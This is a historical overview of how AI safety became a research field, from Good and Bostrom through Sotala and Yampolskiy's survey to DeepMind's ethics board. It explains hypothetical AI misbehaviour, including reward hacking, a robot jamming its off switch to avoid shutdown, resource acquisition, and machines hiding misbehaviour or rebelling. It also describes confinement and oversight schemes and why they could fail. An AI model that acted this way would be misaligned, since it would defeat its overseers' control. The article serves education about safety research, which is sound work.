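# How AI safety became a research field: laboratory safety boards, research agendas and first surveys, 2014 to 2018 and after

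## AI safety before 2014: the ideas and the few people working on them

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious unintended harm. Early work dealt mostly with systems that nobody could yet build. In 1965, before the field existed, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Organisations that worked on controlling such machines appeared only from 2000 onwards, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The two most important before 2014 were the Singularity Institute in California, which later became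 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University.

### A cleaning robot and its reward

A robot that cleans an office is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. It observes through a camera, and it can drive, vacuum and empty its bin. Its engineers could write a rule for every situation, or they could use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour. It might give the robot one point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt.

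The robot's camera usually shows no dirt when the floor is clean, but it also shows none if the robot parks facing a white wall or drops a cloth over its own lens. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly without doing what its designers meant. The training has not malfunctioned, since the robot does exactly what the rule rewards. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, which here is a clean office. This definition leaves open whose wishes count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole.

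*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists small, harmless, real cases of reward hacking: an agent rode a bicycle in circles around its target, a program paused a game to avoid losing, and a simulated footballer kept touching the ball to earn credit for possession. (The second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) The early field worried about the same gap between score and intention in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. It worried most about a superintelligence, which would far outdo the best human minds in practically every field.

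### Why a cleverer system need not have better goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, argued that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). He thus rejected the natural reply that a very intelligent machine would notice that staring at a white wall is pointless and adopt better aims. He called his claim the "orthogonality thesis", a name taken from geometry. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and goals are the other, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

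Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve counting grains of sand as well as medicine. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would form true moral beliefs, which would then move it to act well. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone without some desire, but Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. He argued that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He even granted, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts which any fully rational being would obey. A machine could still lack the faculty for grasping those facts and have the planning skill that makes it powerful.

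This is a claim about what is possible, not about which goals engineers are likely to produce. Bostrom added that it does not mean giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI drew a hopeful conclusion from it in MIRI's interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville: if almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, so can concern for human welfare. Yampolskiy was not persuaded, because humans, the only general intelligences anyone has met, do revise their deepest aims. Many people learn from early childhood to serve God, he said, and some drop that goal once they know more. Muehlhauser replied that he had done this as a former Christian, but that human minds are "spaghetti code", whereas a machine with the structure of a rational agent would judge any change of goal by the goals it already has. He accepted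 that even such agents change their goals in some circumstances, which nobody had fully identified.

The disagreement is partly about which minds people will build, which the orthogonality thesis cannot settle. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals can exist as idealised mathematical constructions, and then that they can exist as physical machines.

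### Why most goals give reasons to stay on and gather resources

Steve Omohundro, who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems, thought that some of a machine's behaviour could be predicted even if its goal could be almost anything. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. He presented the argument at a conference on AGI in Memphis that March, using the example of a robot that only plays chess. Without very careful design, he said, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

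The reasoning, as Omohundro set it out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript, starts from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number that says how desirable it is. To maximise expected utility is to weight those numbers by how probable each outcome is, add them up for every available action, and take the action with the highest total. A well-known theorem holds that an agent which does not behave this way leaves itself open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and never be better off. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite its own code would have reason to remove such faults, and so would come to resemble a textbook maximiser. The rest follows from the maximising:

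- A change to its utility function would set its future self working for something else, so it has reason to protect the function it has.
- A robot that is off plays no chess.
- Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal.

The cleaning robot, for example, might have four hours left in its working day, worth up to 240 points, when somebody walks over to switch it off. If it does nothing, it earns no more points. If it spends five minutes jamming the switch, it gives up five points but can still earn 235. The robot can therefore score higher by preventing the shutdown, even though survival is not part of its reward function.

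Bostrom generalised the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns without having an urge to do so. He also allowed more exceptions than Omohundro. An agent might alter its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, or skip knowledge that isn't worth the effort and resources needed to acquire it. The case for limitless expansion is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can spread using few resources, and much weaker for one that faces competitors of similar power.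 But even an agent with a modest goal might not stop acquiring resources. A machine that maximises the probability of having made exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring them to recount the paperclips, so long as no other action had higher expected utility.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled people responding to this in his lectures by standing up, red in the face and screaming. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, makes a calmer objection. It points out that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space, the set of positions and moves that its programmers defined. More computing power lets the program search that space further, but doesn't let it form a plan about its power cable.

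That objection is right about chess programs, which makes them a poor example for Omohundro's argument. It does not refute the argument itself, which concerned systems that choose actions in the world by predicting their results. The calculation about the cleaning robot works only if the robot's model of the office includes the switch, the person and what happens after the switch is pressed. The argument therefore depends on whether people would build systems that take that much of the world into account when planning. A second weak point is the assumption that such systems maximise something. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, often act on anger or sadness and do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence does not require maximising. They consider it unclear whether a superintelligence would be different.

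### The two institutes

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. A "singularity" here is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too rapid for people to comprehend. Timelines Wiki lists the institute's first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features a benevolent machine mind would need. He later proposed that such a machine should carry out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden et al. note that he did not settle how much agreement would be enough.

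Hibbard (2003) also argued, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, that the institute had dismissed government regulation and so overlooked the role politics must play in making AI safe. At some point in the 2000s, the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and shifted its focus to the dangers of anyone building it.

The institute became a research organisation quite late. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate body. It had also handed its training in rational thinking to a sister organisation. In January, MIRI (2013) announced the new name and said that it now did only research. Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working for a place whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". MIRI (2013) recorded only four participants at the institute's first research workshop, in November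 2012: Yudkowsky, two people from Google, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with more prestige and only slightly more staff. In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small portion of it paid for FHI, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, an account of Bostrom and the institute. Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) reports that in the early years Bostrom had three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic funders would pay for it. Sandberg, who worked there, warns that his history is not unbiased, but he openly says that little of the early work concerned AI. FHI began to do more work on AI around 2011. In January of that year it held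 its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, then a new company. It hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

For most of this period, AI safety went by other names. Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) contrasts it with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. Academics more often wrote about "machine ethics", the attempt to give machines moral judgement.

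Yampolskiy says he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and its short form "AI Safety", in 2010. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that, to their knowledge, he was the first to use the phrase in a peer-reviewed publication and to make it popular, though someone may have used it informally before. Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) instead dates the coinage to his 2011 conference paper. Very similar wording is older. Yampolskiy cites a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title, and Hibbard's 2003 critique includes the phrase "creating safe AI". Yampolskiy can fairly claim to have proposed "AI Safety" as the name of a field.

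In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) argued that because people disagree on ethics, nobody could pick the "correct" moral code for a machine, and engineers should aim for machines that are safe and law-abiding. He described the field's grand challenge as developing self-improving systems that could prove their own safety after every round of improvement. In the meantime, he suggested that experts keep a superintelligence sealed off and ask it only "safe questions", ones that people could answer unaided given time. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years to test, might ask which to try first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room to hide a message, and a wrong answer would waste only the three years that an unlucky guess would have wasted anyway. He also wanted review boards that could deny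 funding to research likely to lead to AGI.

Muehlhauser thought that engineering constraints might be enough for limited systems, but that a fully autonomous general intelligence would need goals that matched what people want. Yampolskiy, who named the field and was among its most pessimistic members, answered that fully autonomous machines could never be safe, that people would probably build them anyway, and that he saw no permanent solution.

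His term still spread. MIRI had promoted "Friendly AI", but by August 2014 it was using the newer phrase, in *Groundwork AI Safety Engineering*. The engineering label probably made the subject more acceptable to computer scientists, many of whom had regarded it as science fiction. "Friendly AI" had also been a name for the goal itself, and "AI alignment" replaced it in that use around 2015, according to the Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*.

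### "Superintelligence" and deep learning

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival. By Sandberg's account, the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and in 2014 it became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Its central arguments were already in print. Bostrom had published both theses in 2012, and his best-known illustration, a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its only goal is paperclips, dates from 2003. The book combined this material into one long argument and reached far more readers. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and FHI's funding rose substantially afterwards. Burden et al. say only that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and money that followed. That caution seems right, because machine learning was changing at the same time.

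Neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, had existed for decades. From 2012, faster hardware let researchers train much larger ones with many layers, a method known as deep learning. Results came quickly, first in recognising images and then in playing most Atari video games at human level. The computing power used for the leading systems had doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then doubled roughly every six months for the next five years or so.

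The Atari result bore most directly on the old arguments. A single general program learned dozens of games by trial and error, with the score as its reward, so it had a reward function in the same sense as the cleaning robot. It was nowhere near AGI, and the Utrecht objection applied in full, because its whole world was a game screen with no off switch. But sceptics could no longer dismiss general-purpose, reward-seeking learners as hypothetical. Safety research had been almost entirely theoretical until then, and deep learning gave researchers systems to experiment on.

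## The first survey of proposed responses, 2013 to 2015

By late 2012 people had suggested dozens of ways to keep AGI from doing harm, in philosophy journals, conference papers, popular books and blogs. Kaj Sotala of MIRI, then still called the Singularity Institute, collected them with Roman Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser. When they opened their draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* for comment that November, they wrote that they had never met anyone who knew all the proposals, and they had not known them all themselves before they started.

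MIRI published the finished survey, by Sotala and Yampolskiy, as a technical report in July 2013. In his announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field. MIRI explained that it was too long for a journal, but the physics journal *Physica Scripta* later published it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had reviewed it on his blog, in *Sotala och Yampolskiy om katastrofala AI-scenarier* (2013), and wanted to make it compulsory reading for AI researchers. In March 2014 he organised a meeting at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which led to a special issue of *Physica Scripta*. The journal published the survey online on 19 December 2014 and in its January 2015 issue. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in the meantime, too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to take it properly into account, so their survey records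 the field as it was just before that book.

### Why AGI could be catastrophic

In the journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. They described a gradual and a sudden route to such a disaster.

On the gradual route, firms replace workers with machines wherever machines are cheaper. An AGI that could learn most jobs without being redesigned would make replacing workers even cheaper. People would hand over one decision after another, until they depended on the machines too heavily to take the decisions back.

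The sudden route could start in three ways. First, hardware might advance faster than software, in which case there might already be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies of an AGI when its software arrived. Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed about 10¹⁶, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. Second, machines might design faster chips, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Third, better software might drive Good's intelligence explosion.

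AI research could speed up gradually at first and then suddenly. If machines do their share of the work almost instantly, only the human share takes time. Research then goes twice as fast as before when people still do half the work, which looks manageable, but about a hundred times as fast when they do 1% of it.

None of this would be dangerous if the machines wanted what people want. The survey expressed doubt that anyone could arrange that, because human values are complicated and no moral theory had captured them. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. Getting most values right might not be enough either. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that respected every human value except novelty, and filled the solar system with minds repeating one ideal experience for ever.

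Several critics thought superintelligence impossible. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed out that there were no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that AGIs would not need to be much cleverer than people to be dangerous, since they could copy themselves, coordinate closely and think faster. This is a good reply to McDermott, but it leaves open how fast the change would happen, and many of the proposals depended on that. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted responses that would work whether the change was fast or slow. They also insisted that a response had to make nearly all AGIs safe, or stop the rest from doing much damage. Most of the proposals they reviewed failed that requirement.

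### What society could do

The survey groups the proposals by where the safeguard is applied. Society can act on the people who build AGI, engineers can restrict a finished system from outside, or they can design the system to be safe from the start. For the cleaning robot, examples would be a licensing law for its builders, a locked door and a better goal.

The simplest social response was to do nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime", saying it distracted people from more immediate threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy compared AGI with asteroids, which people consider worth studying even though a high estimate, one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years, gives a chance of only about 0.1% per century. They thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely. They added that experts had predicted AGI so badly that nobody should feel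 sure it was either near or far off.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed bringing AGIs into the existing legal order. He argued that if they respected property rights, what they wanted would matter much less, just as retired people keep their savings even though the young could band together and take them. The survey countered with the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The horses that lost their jobs could have kept them at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. The proposal also requires someone to enforce the law against very powerful AGIs, and since only other AGIs could eventually do this, safe AGIs would have to exist first.

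Calls for regulation ranged from Yampolskiy's review boards to a treaty under which states would restrict or suspend research once an expert body found a "reasonable level of concern". The case for regulation was that countries had successfully put many technologies under international rules, and that an unregulated arms race looked like one of the worst possible outcomes. But one uncooperative country could defeat the scheme, AGI research would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI. The survey supported regulation but left open which kind would work. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis that drew many of its proposed interventions from the survey, includes review boards and repeats two worries about them, that a board might misjudge a project's risk and that it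 would miss secret projects.

Others hoped to improve people instead, mainly by "uploading", which means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. A team of uploaded researchers running at high speed could do years of safety work in a short time. Yudkowsky thought AGI would probably come first. By analogy, he argued that it is easier to build a Boeing 747 from the principles of flight than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. The survey predicted that AGIs would eventually overtake uploads, so uploading could at best buy time.

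Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected only one class of social proposal outright, giving up the technology. Anthony Berglas had wanted to stop the production of more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, though he later told them he no longer thought this could work. The essayist Gwern Branwen noted that progress in chips depends on a few very expensive factories, which governments could easily find and regulate. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that no society had ever permanently renounced a technology with so many uses. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper written for the British government's AI safety summit, also recommends limits on computing power, but only to restrain a very small number of dangerous systems. The survey's objection has less force against this narrower plan, which would leave most AI alone.

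### Constraints from outside

The best argument for confinement, Yampolskiy's proposal to seal an AGI off, was that a team might build an AGI without expecting to, and cheap, ready-made tools would give the team some protection while the system was still limited. But a perfectly sealed system is useless, because its owners cannot even observe it, and any channel that makes it useful also gives it some influence over them. Most writers agreed that confinement could buy time with weaker systems but would fail against a far more intelligent one. The survey also warned that a team might run an elementary procedure and feel that it had done its duty.

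Because people may be unable to guard a mind much cleverer than their own, Armstrong suggested a chain in which people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Each step looks manageable, but the whole chain fails if any step fails, and somebody still has to build a trustworthy first machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this might be harder than making a single safe system. Researchers later studied a similar problem called scalable oversight, which means supervising a system well when people can check only a small part of what it does or cannot easily judge it.

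### Constraints built into the design

The mildest design constraint was the "oracle", an AGI that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who later became a major funder of the field, argued that such a system could work like a calculator and leave every decision to people. The survey's main concern was that owners might let the system act on its own. High-frequency trading programs already made decisions too quickly for any person to approve, and a firm whose rivals let their machines act would be under pressure to do the same. People might also stop checking the answers. Critics of APACHE, a program that advised doctors, had warned in 1992 that its recommendations could become hard to challenge and end up dictating treatment.

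An AGI that acts on its own needs acceptable goals, but attempts to write such goals as rules had gone badly. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are too vague to program and, if made precise, contradict one another in many situations. A machine that followed classical utilitarianism might rewire people to feel nothing but pleasure.

In value learning, a machine learns what people want instead of being given written goals. In a version by Daniel Dewey of FHI, the machine starts with a range of guesses about what people want, gives each a probability, and chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the cleaning robot considers it equally likely that its owner wants a clean office or a camera picture without dirt. Vacuuming is worth 10 points on either guess. Facing the white wall is worth 12 if the owner wants the picture and nothing if the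 owner wants a clean office, which averages 6, so the robot vacuums. A robot rewarded only for the picture would face the wall, because 12 points is more than 10. If the owner turns the robot back towards the room, that is evidence that the owner wants a clean office.

People have no consistent list of wants for a machine to find, because their desires change and conflict. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to want it. Some writers therefore proposed that the machine should learn what people would want on reflection, as in Yudkowsky's scheme for following humanity's idealised wishes. One reading of that scheme would require a model of everyone on Earth and of how their values would develop. The machine would also have to behave safely before it had finished the calculation.

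Sotala and Yampolskiy were much more critical of reinforcement learning, because a machine trained that way stays safe only while people can prevent reward hacking. Hibbard had proposed training machines to value human happiness, but withdrew the idea because such a machine could raise its score by altering people against their will. Sotala and Yampolskiy had more hope for AGIs modelled closely on the human mind, which might learn human values much as children do. But even a small difference from the human mind could produce alien values, and ordinary humans often abuse power.

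Formal verification would require a machine to prove, before it changed its own code, that the change left its goals intact. The survey described proof as the only way to be highly confident in a system. It also cautioned that attackers have broken cryptographic protocols that experts had proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that did not hold in practice.

Other designs aimed to weaken the machine's motive to resist people. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, suggested goals that are easy to satisfy. If a machine gets 99% of its maximum reward by cooperating, and would get 100% from a successful rebellion and nothing from a failed one, it should rebel only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. The same arrangement also gives it a reason to hide anything that people might take for misbehaviour. Armstrong proposed making a machine indifferent to a particular event,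 such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, so that it has no reason to prevent that event.

### What the authors favoured

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, oracles and built-in weaknesses. They thought each could reduce the risk somewhat or help a careful team, but they regarded none as a solution. A careful team's precautions do not restrain a careless team elsewhere, and competition gives every team a reason to relax its own.

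In the long term, therefore, somebody would have to build AGIs that were safe while acting freely. The authors thought value learning was the most reliable approach if anyone could make it work, because it was the only proposal for specifying goals that seriously tried to account for the complexity of human values. Their second choice was human-like designs, which they considered easier to build but less dependable. Formal verification would support either approach. They also agreed with those who saw funding research on safe AGI as the main response, so their survey was partly an argument for the field it described.

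### The survey as evidence about the field

The survey was not neutral. Sotala gave MIRI as his affiliation, and according to the notice of the draft, its comments were written from roughly the institute's point of view. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people had proposed than of which proposals were good.

About 50 of the survey's 314 references, or one in six, are blog posts, web pages, unpublished manuscripts or papers that institutes published themselves. These mattered more than their number suggests, because they were the source of Karnofsky's case for oracles, Shulman's easily satisfied machine, Armstrong's indifference and Yudkowsky's idealised wishes. Much of the rest is philosophy, machine ethics, economics, law and psychology, and very little of it reports an experiment on making a machine safe. The few working systems in the survey include programs by Michael Anderson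 and colleagues, which used experts' judgements of particular cases to learn rules for settling conflicts between moral duties.

The survey discusses neural networks only in its subsection on human-like AGI. It mentions that such networks can learn patterns nobody has spelled out, and might learn moral principles in the same way, before turning to designs built from separate modules for memory and attention. The survey generally assumes that programmers would understand what they had built. It says that an AGI programmed by traditional means would have to be easy for its engineers to modify, or the software project would be unmanageable. That is not true of a deep network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training rather than by engineers. The survey also warns that rewarding a machine for good behaviour may make it behave well in tests without making it safe elsewhere,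 and this warning does apply to trained systems.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of the surveys that followed, cites Sotala and Yampolskiy's as the field's earlier extensive survey. By then researchers were working on several of its proposals. Machine learning researchers had taken up value learning as the study of how to infer goals from human judgements, often combining it with the reinforcement learning that Sotala and Yampolskiy had dismissed. Armstrong's indifference proposal had led to mathematical work on machines that do not resist interruption, and proofs about self-modifying machines had become part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason. Uploading and the hand-built human-like designs faded from the mainstream of the field. Oracles arrived as chatbots that could only answer questions, and within a few years their makers let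 them browse the web and run code, much as Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected.

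## DeepMind's safety board and the talks with Google, 2014 to 2019

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started it in 2010, and they sold it on two conditions. An independent board would oversee any AGI that DeepMind built, and nobody would use its technology for military purposes. The board is known to have met only once, in August 2015. The founders then spent several years trying to negotiate a stronger safeguard, but failed.

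The fullest account of those years is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind for which Hassabis gave him unusual access. *Colossus* magazine published an excerpt. Other reporting supports much of the story, but not every detail.

### Why the founders wanted terms

All three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a *New York Times* investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues based on conversations with more than 80 people. Legg was the bleakest of the three in public. He had told an interviewer that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, and he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". The *Huffington Post* repeated the remark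 after the sale, in an article that Currier quoted on an ethics blog.

The founders concluded that they were the right people to build AGI because they understood its risks. Suleyman said the aim was to reduce the technology's downsides, and that this did not require stopping or pausing its development. But this reasoning holds only while the people who understand the risks are in charge. Hassabis seems to have seen this, since he had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, and he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous.

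Staying independent became too expensive for DeepMind. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his graduate students auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won the three researchers for $44 million. Late that year Thiel decided that investing more in DeepMind would cost too much, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. By then Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the laboratory. The founders' two conditions were a substitute for the independence they would lose in a sale.

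It is less clear how much the conditions affected the choice of buyer. Metz and colleagues report that Google offered $650 million, while Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a larger payout but refused the conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (January 2017) that, as far as he knew, Google's bid was not the best financially and DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board. He added that he had not been privy to the negotiations.

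Mallaby's history, as the LessWrong reviewer summarises it, puts less weight on the conditions. In this account, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The two accounts are compatible. The conditions probably helped to rule out Facebook, but a buyer who accepted them and had no computing power to offer would not have got the company either. Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014 and lost to Google.

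### What leaked and what the companies confirmed

The public learned of the board from a leak on 26 January 2014, when the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure nobody abused DeepMind's technology. The report cited two people familiar with the deal. The Huffington Post soon confirmed the story through its own reporting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google had confirmed the purchase, but Google's announcement did not confirm the board.

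The early reports also disagreed about what the board would be able to do. SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* describes a board that would decide what Google could and could not use the technology for, which amounts to a veto over DeepMind's new owner. Tallinn later described a body that would "oversee and consult" on DeepMind's operations, which could mean only giving advice. Metz and colleagues describe oversight of AGI technology in particular. A board limited to AGI would have had nothing to rule on in 2014, and might have had no say over anything DeepMind built for Google before AGI existed.

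Outsiders speculated about the board's purpose. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) wondered whether DeepMind's founders saw it as a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. A ban on military use would therefore have restricted work Google might plausibly have done.

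Confirmation of the terms came gradually, mostly from Hassabis. In an early interview carried by 9to5Google, he acknowledged that he was setting up an ethics board inside Google. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, laughing, but he added that the company was on the first rungs of the ladder. Android Authority reported that, ahead of a meeting on AI ethics planned for New York in early 2016, Hassabis said an ethics committee had been a condition of the sale. It also wrote that DeepMind refused to let anyone use its technology for weapons or military purposes. Both terms are therefore well supported, the board by Hassabis himself and the military ban by later reporting. But Hassabis was now describing an internal committee, whereas Metz and colleagues say the founders had insisted on an independent board.

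### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Metz and colleagues attribute this to three people familiar with the meeting. Musk attended, as did Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had pushed for the purchase of DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, was also there. Hassabis and his colleagues presented DeepMind's plans.

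Musk had become interested in the subject in the same SpaceX building, over lunch with Hassabis about two years before the sale. He told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars in case disaster struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might be such a disaster, and that they could follow people to Mars. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, according to *The control key* (2023), and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. Google's purchase ended his stake, but a seat on the safety board gave him another way to watch the company, without any control over it.

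Hassabis had his own reason to invite powerful people who might otherwise become rivals. He hoped that the best AI developers would work as a single team, like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to cut corners to stay ahead. A board that brought together Google, Musk and Hoffman could serve that aim as well as supervise DeepMind.

The meeting produced no known agreement, and a quarrel between Musk and Page a few weeks earlier may explain why. At Musk's birthday party that summer, Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species over digital life. Two of the board's most powerful members therefore disagreed about whether the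 replacement of humanity by machines would be a harm, which is much harder for a safety board to work with than a disagreement about how likely a harm is.

The founding of OpenAI made a second meeting impossible. Around the time of the SpaceX meeting, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, and several researchers. By the end of the year they had launched OpenAI as a rival laboratory, and Hoffman later sat on its board. Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis.

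That was Hassabis's view. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was motivated by his conviction that Page was dead wrong about AI and his anger at having lost DeepMind. But even if Musk's motives were entirely honourable, the board could not have continued. Its members had to see DeepMind's confidential plans to judge them, and DeepMind could hardly keep showing those plans to the backers of a competitor.

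DeepMind's founders wanted board members who understood AGI, took its dangers seriously and did not depend on Google. Few people in 2015 met all three requirements, and anyone who did and was also very rich was an obvious candidate to start another laboratory.

### The public record

None of this was public at the time. In January 2016, about five months after the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a strong professional at the board game Go. At the press conference, the *Guardian* asked Hassabis whether he would say anything about the ethics board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he answered. He said that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters, that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that nothing worth announcing had happened yet.

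Hassabis was accurate in saying "convened", since the board had met, but "progressing very well" is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account, in which the board ended almost as soon as it began. He may have been thinking of the replacement that he and his co-founders hoped to negotiate with Google, or he may have been protecting the company. Anyone who relied on his answer would have believed that a working board was overseeing DeepMind.

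Suleyman was a little more open. Nature World News (2016) reported him saying that the board would focus on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it was meant to address were decades away. When someone asked what gave Google the right to choose the board's members without oversight, he said he had asked Page exactly that. Nature World News also reported that Google was assembling a wider team of academics, lawyers and economists to study the issue, but that only three or four people were working on it.

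A year after Hassabis's answer, the *Guardian* asked about the board again. DeepMind had still not said who was on it or what it discussed, and would not confirm that it had ever officially met. The paper had asked DeepMind and Google several times since the sale, and Hassabis's reply was the only on-the-record answer it had received. This time a spokesperson said that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that bringing them up to date took a lot of time. This suggests that the company was still looking for members. Lucid.AI, a much less prominent firm in Texas, had already published the names of its ethics board's six members.

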